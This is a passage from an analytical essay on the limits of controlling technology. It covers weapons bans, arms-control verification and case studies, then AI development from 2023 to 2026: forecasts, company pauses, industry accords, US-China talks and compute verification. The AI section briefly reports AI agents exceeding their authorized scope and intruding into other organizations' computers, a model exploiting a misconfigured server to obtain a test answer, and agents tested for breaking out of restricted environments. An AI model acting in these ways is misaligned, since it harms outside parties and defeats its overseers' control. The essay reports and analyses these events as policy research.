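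Sandberg's review is more useful in one respect, because he looked at failures as well as successes. He concludes that a ban can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious;
- few people want it;
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

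American law on online gambling shows the value of enforcing a rule at a single point. In 2006 Congress stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Millions of gamblers would have ignored such a rule, but a few thousand banks could obey it, and for some years no large market aimed at Americans developed. Strong encryption, by contrast, met all three of Sandberg's conditions for failure. The American government treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, but supporters of one free program, PGP, got around the rules by printing its code in a book that anyone could take abroad and scan.

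Sandberg also finds that research and business are easier to stop than the technology itself, because researchers want funding and a good reputation, and companies fear lawsuits. Decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, but criminals kept producing them and found better ways to make some.

Foresight is not among Sandberg's conditions. This may be because poor prediction rarely defeats a ban, or because people seldom try to ban a technology until they have foreseen or suffered harm from it.

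### What makes a weapons ban last

Weapons are the hardest test of control, since a state may win a war by breaking a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. It counts an attempt as successful only if states actually limited what they developed, produced, deployed or used. By this standard, successful arms control is the exception, and most successes have some violators.

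They explain a limit's success by how desirable and how feasible it is. They judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value, which matters most, against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to stability or the social order. They judge feasibility by whether the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear, whether states can comply in practice and check on one another, and how many states have to agree.

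The rules for submarines failed because states could hardly comply. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, governments agreed that a submarine must warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the crew's safety. But to do this a submarine had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it or radio its position to warships. Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rules at the start of the Second World War but began relaxing those orders within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

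Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually do better than rules about how to use a weapon. Governments agreed on rules for landmines in 1980, but by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, many of them unmarked. After a complete ban in 1997, states destroyed over 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals. Competition usually does less to undermine limits on use than to undermine complete bans, but armies at war have no government above them to enforce such limits, so they need a line that both sides can recognize under pressure.

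The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts this behavior from states that lose their protection from a rival.

Fear of retaliation can restrain states more effectively than law. During the Second World War, Germany used poison gas to murder people who could not retaliate in kind, but not against powers that could. According to Scharre and Lamberth, an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success.

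A signed treaty may not involve much restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state that signs for advantage, because the limits will hurt its rival more, may give up nothing it wanted. Treaties can also leave wider military competition unchanged. *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (Altmann, 2020) finds preventive elements in several agreements, including those on nuclear tests and on biological and chemical weapons, but concludes that they did not slow the general advance of military technology.

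### Why rivals seldom agree to inspections

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. If two rivals each cut their forces by the same proportion, they could often keep the balance between them and save a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they don't do this because inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal how to attack it. They consider the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

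In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A watches for cheating. If B cheats, it pays a cost k and succeeds in arming with probability λ in each period. Success would be worth G more to B than the outcome it gets if the deal breaks down. A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. S is the total amount the two states gain by having a deal, and therefore the most that A can offer B for complying. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, a deal can keep B honest if

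[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is what B would lose, multiplied by the probability that A finds out, either because the new weapons become obvious or because A detects the attempt first.

Suppose, as an illustration, that k is 1, λ is 0.2 and S is 5. If G is 20, the temptation is 3 and A needs to detect at least half of all attempts. If G is 25, the temptation is 4 and A needs to detect three-quarters. Now suppose that any inspections that catch more than 60 per cent of attempts would also show A where B's defences are weak, so that A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. A deal is then possible when G is 20 but not when G is 25, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

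Coe and Vaynman show that in their model a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying. The obstacle is that inspectors might see other things as well.

Their best evidence comes from the period between the world wars, because the same states were negotiating about different weapons. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could see them. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their largest ships without inspections, and the limits lasted about fourteen years. Air forces and armies were harder to monitor, since factories could switch from civil aircraft to bombers and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Only inspectors could have verified limits on them. The British navy opposed inspections because they would have revealed its dangerously low stocks of war material,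 and ministers feared that France would learn how little a British promise of protection was worth. The great powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies.

In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of the others.

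Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is more contentious. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that the obstruction was worst at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that hid weapons and also guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. They conclude that the war of 2003 would have been avoided if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without putting Saddam at risk. That is probably too strong, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials wanted to do so whatever the inspectors found.

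The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large races, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably objects that rivals must be willing to make a deal before they can sensibly discuss how to verify it. Nixon's offer on MIRVs shows that a demand for inspections can be a pretext for avoiding a deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that even leaders who want superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a treaty. But such a treaty requires the other side to accept permanent inferiority, which the Soviet Union had no intention of doing.

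Inspectors whom both sides trust, better sensors and more open societies could make the dilemma less severe. In later work, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman adds that political upheaval within a state can make an agreement possible. The 1987 missile treaty, which followed a change of leadership in Moscow, seems to be an example.

Technologies with civilian uses are especially hard to control. States want to limit the military uses of such technologies without losing the civilian ones, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have taken the extreme step of banning all motor vehicles between the world wars. Mechanized armies would then have been much easier to detect, but there would have been no cars or lorries.

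### Eight cases

The table compares eight attempts to control a technology. Its entries on demand, substitutes and foresight are rough judgments, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Demand | Substitutes | Foresight | Verification | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | An ally's protection, for some states | Good | Inspectors and satellites, with some evasion | Since 1970 | Nine nuclear states, where many expected 25 to 30 |
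| Biological weapons | Low in Washington after 1969, high in Moscow | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Good | Almost none | Since 1975 | No large-scale use, but massive secret Soviet cheating |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Lasers that dazzle, ordinary weapons | Good, before any use in battle | States' own observation | Since 1995 | No army openly fields them |
| Weather modification in war | Low, because it was unreliable | Ordinary weapons | Partial | States' own observation, complaints to the UN | Since the 1970s | No effective weapon exists |
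| CFCs | High | Few ready in 1987, more soon after | Good after 1974 | Trade records and air samples | Since 1989 | Production almost ended |
| Strong encryption | High | None | Fair | Almost none | Under ten years of serious effort | Failure |
| Human reproductive cloning | Low | Fertility treatment, adoption | Good for medical risks | Weak | Since the late 1990s | No confirmed birth |
| Recombinant DNA | High | Few | Poor, with experts divided | Funders and safety committees | Pause of under two years, then rules | Research resumed, with no known disaster |

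Few of the eight pass all four tests. Weather modification fails on feasibility because, as Sandberg notes, militarily useful control of the weather still doesn't exist. Recombinant DNA fails on duration, though the laboratory rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar meeting of scientists are a good example of limits on use. Blinding lasers were certainly feasible, since a Chinese state company was advertising one in 1995 and the American army cancelled a similar weapon that year. But the ban allows armies to dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serves much of the same purpose. Encryption passes the first three tests, but the attempt to control it failed.

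Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, CFCs and cloning are more disputed.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Scharre and Lamberth call the Non-Proliferation Treaty a tremendous success compared with what people expected around 1970. A determinist can answer that the most powerful rivals all built the bomb anyway. Many of the countries that didn't, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead.

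This answer works less well for Argentina and Brazil, which were regional rivals and were not protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Both worked on enriching uranium in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, then replaced their military governments with civilian ones. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Determinists can fairly say that the two were never bitter enemies. Still, each chose to stop even though its rival was close behind in a technology that promised a large advantage.

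So nuclear weapons provide strong evidence that states can spend half a century slowing the spread of something they want, but no evidence that the world could have gone without the bomb. The restraint is also not secure, because governments have abandoned several related agreements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights. It adds that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

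President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, even though American trials over the Pacific had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Some of his advisers argued that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones, and that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but didn't provide for inspectors.

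The Soviet Union signed the convention and greatly expanded its own programme, much of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

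Determinists can say that the ban restrained only those who had no use for the weapons. That is partly true, but it makes value look like a fixed property of the weapon. Two superpowers, each with thousands of nuclear warheads, judged the same technology in opposite ways within a few years. The United States then went without biological weapons for two decades while its main rival prepared them on a huge scale, and it is hard to find anything that it lost by doing so. Premise (3) would lead one to expect a loss. (The Americans may have been lucky, of course, since the two countries never fought, and they could hardly have felt pressure from a programme whose size they didn't know.)

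The aftermath fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger defence and business secrets without catching many cheats.

### CFCs and cloning

International controls on CFCs helped to create the substitutes for them, much as public money later made solar power competitive. Determinists usually set the CFC case aside because industry had substitutes, but few of these were ready for sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for alternatives after the first warnings in 1974 and largely stopped around 1980, when stricter rules seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked expensive. Once the protocol guaranteed a market for replacements, chemical companies developed them within a few years.

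The protocol also gave governments less reason to stay out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay to phase them out. Scientists could check the results by sampling the air, without inspecting military bases. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

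A determinist can correctly reply that substitutes for CFCs were there to be found, and that the next dangerous chemical may have none. But governments had to start acting before they knew how good the substitutes would be. The statement that CFCs had good substitutes describes 1995 better than 1985.

Many countries banned human cloning soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and no birth of a human clone has been confirmed since. Sandberg thinks the bans worked simply because demand is very low. Supporters of restraint can object that demand is hard to measure when the product is illegal and widely condemned. Some people pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, so some might pay to clone a child. It's also unclear how feasible human cloning is. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, but Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

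Sandberg's argument is probably the stronger one. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered the genes of human embryos in 2018 without state oversight, which shows that one determined researcher can break a strong taboo. No one is known to have cloned a human, which suggests that few people want to very much. The absence of human cloning is therefore evidence against the idea that people eventually do everything they can. It isn't evidence against Dafoe's theory of competition because, as the Mechanize founders noted, cloning gives a country no early advantage.

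### Two readings of the same record

Determinists argue that societies give up only technologies they value little. Cloning, blinding lasers and weather control offered small advantages, CFCs had replacements, and encryption, which people badly wanted, escaped control. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) applies this view to weapons and scoffs at the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they regard as critical to their political goals. Scharre and Lamberth accept part of the argument, since many of the weapons that states have controlled were not very effective, but they consider it too simple. Poison gas has real military value, if only because it makes the enemy fight in masks, yet most states have refrained from using it.

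On the restraint reading, people judge a technology to be of little value because they have managed without it. Poison gas shows how this might happen. Before the Second World War, governments expected bombers to drop it on cities, and by September 1939 Britain had given out about 38 million gas masks. Anyone assessing weapons that month would have ranked gas highly. The main powers in Europe then fought for almost six years without using it against one another's armies or cities, and it became easy to say that gas had never been worth much. The masks complicate this, because defences reduce what an attacker can gain. But the British government recorded its fears before the outcome was known, so hindsight could not have shaped them as it could a historian's later ranking.

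The two readings could both be right about different cases. More examples won't settle which reading is right for a given case as long as the people who choose the examples also judge how valuable each technology is. Drago's charge that determinism is unfalsifiable applies to both sides here, since a supporter of restraint can always claim that an abandoned technology would have been valuable.

### How to code the cases fairly

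A study could get round this by keeping those who judge a technology's value from knowing what became of it. It might proceed as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of technologies from old documents, such as military research plans, patent filings and published forecasts. They include those that people built as well as those they didn't.
2. For each technology, they assemble a file of papers from before the main decision and remove names where they can.
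3. One group of coders uses only these files to rate how much each capable actor stood to gain, what substitutes were available, how close its rivals were, what harms people foresaw and how easily others could detect a violation.
4. Engineers separately judge whether the design would have worked. They may use present-day knowledge but aren't told whether anybody built it.
5. Another group records who held back after 10, 25 and 50 years, and whether they did so because of the danger, a treaty, the cost or something else.

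The two readings then make different predictions. Suppose 40 feasible technologies scored high on expected gain, had no good substitute and were within reach of at least two rivals. If all the capable rivals held back for 25 years in only one or two cases, the determinists would be right for most practical purposes. If they did so in ten, determinists could no longer say that only low-value technologies are forgone. The reasons for holding back would matter too, because ten projects that governments dropped to save money would not show that people can restrain a technology because it is dangerous.

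The coding has to treat each actor separately. A single score for biological weapons would hide the difference between the United States and the Soviet Union. One for nuclear weapons would group West Germany, which had a powerful ally, with Argentina, which did not rely on one. The coding also has to distinguish a joint decision to do without a weapon from an agreement among those who have it to keep it from others.

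Coders would still recognize an atomic bomb with the names removed, so the study would have to rely mostly on less famous cases. The old files would also contain a lot of salesmanship, since the people who proposed a weapon usually wanted money to build it. Estimates by rivals and budget officials would help correct for that, but secrecy is harder to handle. Restraint will look rarer in the sample than it was if governments still classify the most valuable projects they abandoned, and more common if they hide violations, as the Soviet Union did for almost twenty years.

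## AI development from 2023 to 2026 as a test

Anyone who studies a past technology knows how it turned out, which makes it hard to judge fairly what people at the time could have known or done. AI partly avoids this problem because forecasters and companies have recorded predictions and promises before the outcome is known. Many people who build AI also believe that its development is hard to predict and coordinate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed AI up, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

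### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to have a known answer.

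AI progress surprised both the experts and the superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. AI systems also achieved results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading that the superforecasters had given probabilities of between 7 and 20 per cent, and the experts between 21 and 44 per cent.

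These four mistakes probably shouldn't be counted separately, since the rapid improvement of language models explains most of them. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about every technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute later found the same error over much shorter periods. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a panel surveyed in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had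 already solved three between them. The panel still underestimated progress, but by less than the percentages suggest.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert takes to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organization METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one new model.

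Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests hacking skills, apparently in part because some forecasters judged how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Extending trends also worked well in the 2022 study, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that did only this. This agrees with Albright's finding about computing forecasts from 1967.

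The forecasting record is mixed, but the worst errors about AI were mostly underestimates of how fast it would advance. A government that expects a capability in 2030 and gets it in 2026 has four fewer years to write rules than it planned for.

### Forecasts of harm

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) exceeded their authorized scope and got into other organizations' computers. Researchers had predicted this general kind of harm for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves from interference, whatever their goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead authors included Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, discussed systems that cause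 damage while pursuing a goal or find illegitimate ways to score well. In September 2024 OpenAI reported a smaller incident, in which a model taking a hacking test found a badly configured server and used it to get the answer in a way the testers hadn't intended.

The predictions were right about the mechanism but vague about nearly everything else. The 2016 paper's main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Readers could not have worked out from it which companies would be affected, or when. Some warnings about AI also turned out to be exaggerated. OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence that misuse had occurred.

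The incidents of 2026 are poor evidence for premise (2) because, in the terms used for lead and asbestos, they were harms that people had warned of. Safety researchers had already described how capable AI systems might misbehave, although forecasters underestimated how quickly systems would become capable.

However, people who forecast capabilities correctly aren't necessarily reliable about harm. In the 2022 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their views on long-term catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public.

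### What companies did under pressure

Anthropic, a company known for caution, provides some of the best evidence that competition drives AI development. In 2023 it pledged to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. The version of its policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and whether Anthropic would pause now depends partly on its competitors' progress.

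Commercial and political pressures also discourage AI companies from slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But competition has partly driven their progress, both were preparing for enormous public offerings, and the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China.

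Yet both companies held back during 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI paused again in September and, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, resumed on 1 October. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of its successor nearly two months later.

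Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

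| Company | What it held back | Prompted by | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | An incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | An incident | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in testing | Nearly two months until its successor |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks |

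It is hard to say how much these decisions hurt the companies. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and compliance work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, so the delay was more than symbolic. But smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. OpenAI put off its listing until next year but was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so its investors don't seem to have been scared off.

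None of the pauses lasted long, and rivals didn't pause at the same time. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic was delaying its next model, and advertised that it beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work.

The pauses show that a company in a fierce race can slow down even if its rivals don't, but they don't show that it can do so for long. A company three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front, as we would expect from race models. A better test would be a company that stopped for six months with a rival three months behind. None of the pauses is nearly long enough to pass the fourth test for past technologies.

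Amodei argues that competition can also spread caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set the example, and that its racing makes others race too. Both effects are plausible. A safety practice that helps a company hire will probably spread without any agreement, but a long pause is less likely to because it makes the company's products worse than its rivals'.

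### Letters, promises and an accord

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case people needed more time. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Establishing common knowledge is the right remedy if the companies are in a stag hunt.

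Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. If these companies were in a stag hunt and believed one another, they could have slowed down together. They might still have disagreed about how much to slow down, or doubted that the others meant it, since a company could endorse an essay without slowing down.

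On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January date. These measures might make the companies' work safer, but none requires a company to slow down.

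By 30 November Amodei had concluded that promises weren't enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He suggested independent audits, outside evaluators working at the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Congress had passed no new law since Amodei's first essay eleven weeks earlier.

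Amodei's request for enforcement suggests that he thinks at least one competitor would break a voluntary agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, instead called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. The charge should be taken seriously, given Canada's long ban on margarine. Legislators could exempt small developers, but safety advocates reply that small models are risky too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The companies' financial stake in the rules is a reason to examine each rule closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

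### The United States and China

A law that binds American companies leaves their Chinese competitors free to continue. After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

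For a US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

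The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, went slightly further. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

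Competition continued in the week of the summit, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also says that China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States could delay for a fairly long time without losing its lead. But McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and the United States has misjudged a rival before, with Soviet missiles, which is a reason for some caution about official estimates.

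### Whether anyone could check

The Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer considered a target carefully or just approved what the software recommended. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

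Limits on training are more promising, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use this:

1. Chips in large data centres occasionally record a coded fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
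4. They check that the fingerprints match the developer's record, and that the record describes a permitted run.

The sample can be small. If a country secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one of them. The fingerprints don't reveal the model, which partly addresses Coe and Vaynman's point that rivals refuse inspections that expose too much. A data centre that both sides trust would still have to compare the fingerprints with the developer's records.

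This scheme can't find chips that a country never declared. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and three colleagues reviewed ten methods that could help, including satellite images, monitoring of energy use, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. Each method has weaknesses, so the four recommend using several together. A country could still train a dangerous model on fewer chips as training methods improve, and neither proposal has been tested between hostile states. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world still lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

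### When the rules arrived

According to premise (3), rivals adopt a technology before any rules exist. For AI, this is roughly true of new laws. The main rules came long after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

| Rule | Original start | Actual or current start | Months after ChatGPT's release |
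|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | February 2025 | 26 |
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's law on the most advanced models | January 2026 | January 2026 | 37 |
| New York's law on the most advanced models | January 2027 | January 2027 | 49 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 60 |

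Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was supposed to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it.

Older laws filled part of the gap. Italy's privacy regulator used data-protection law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI changed how it informed users and handled their data, and the service returned about a month later. A country without an AI law can therefore still correct some of what an AI company does, if the harm resembles one its existing laws cover.

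The European case also makes it fairly easy to distinguish the effects of slow lawmaking from those of rivalry. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so it didn't wait for wide adoption. But its draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. The Commission hadn't foreseen the need for duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added reasonably quickly during the negotiations. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, both because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and because the Commission wanted to reduce burdens on European firms that compete with foreign ones. A faster standards process would have removed only the first reason for the delay.

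Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that US federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years. They also write that American politicians often describe AI as a race that one country will win, which makes caution look unpatriotic. This may explain why states have gone ahead with AI regulation while Congress hasn't, since a governor has less reason than a president to worry about China.

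### What each view can claim

The larger pattern fits the determinists' view. No leading company has given up the technology, every completed pause was short, Anthropic weakened its pledge, and the governments that talk about guardrails are also trying to stay ahead. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who think the path of AI is already fixed, allowed for delays. But they would have had trouble predicting that leading companies would ask to be restrained by law. If Congress passes such laws, the companies will be less free to race.

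Those who think control works by correcting mistakes can point to OpenAI. During its September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and cut off internet access before resuming training. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, and had not verified the company's fixes. The incidents were also small enough to survive, so OpenAI's success with them doesn't show that it could recover from a much worse failure.

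Supporters of acting early on partial foresight have a good case that the kind of harm was foreseeable, because researchers had described it long before the incidents. Anthropic's November delay is also an example of what they recommend, since it came before any particular accident. Their case is weaker on timing, because a precaution planned for 2028 comes too late for a capability that arrives in 2026.

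Four years of one technology can't settle which view is right in general. AI is unusual in being easier to control than the car in one way, because a few companies and chip makers dominate the most advanced work, and harder in another, because anyone can copy a finished model in minutes. The most important outcomes are also still unknown. Several of the laws haven't taken effect, the joint guardrails don't exist yet, and nobody knows whether Anthropic will resume in January. Dafoe's theory is about change over generations, and he would expect plenty of local choice in any four-year period.

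Most of what has happened so far is also compatible with all three views. Suppose someone starts by giving determinism a 50 per cent probability, and thinks four years of short pauses and late rules were 90 per cent likely if it is true and 70 per cent likely if it is false. The evidence should raise their probability for determinism to about 56 per cent.

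## How the two limits affect each other

The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow development complained of both limits. Solving one can change how hard the other is, because poor foresight often affects what rivals are willing to agree to, and rivalry affects how much anyone can foresee.

### Two rivals deciding whether to wait

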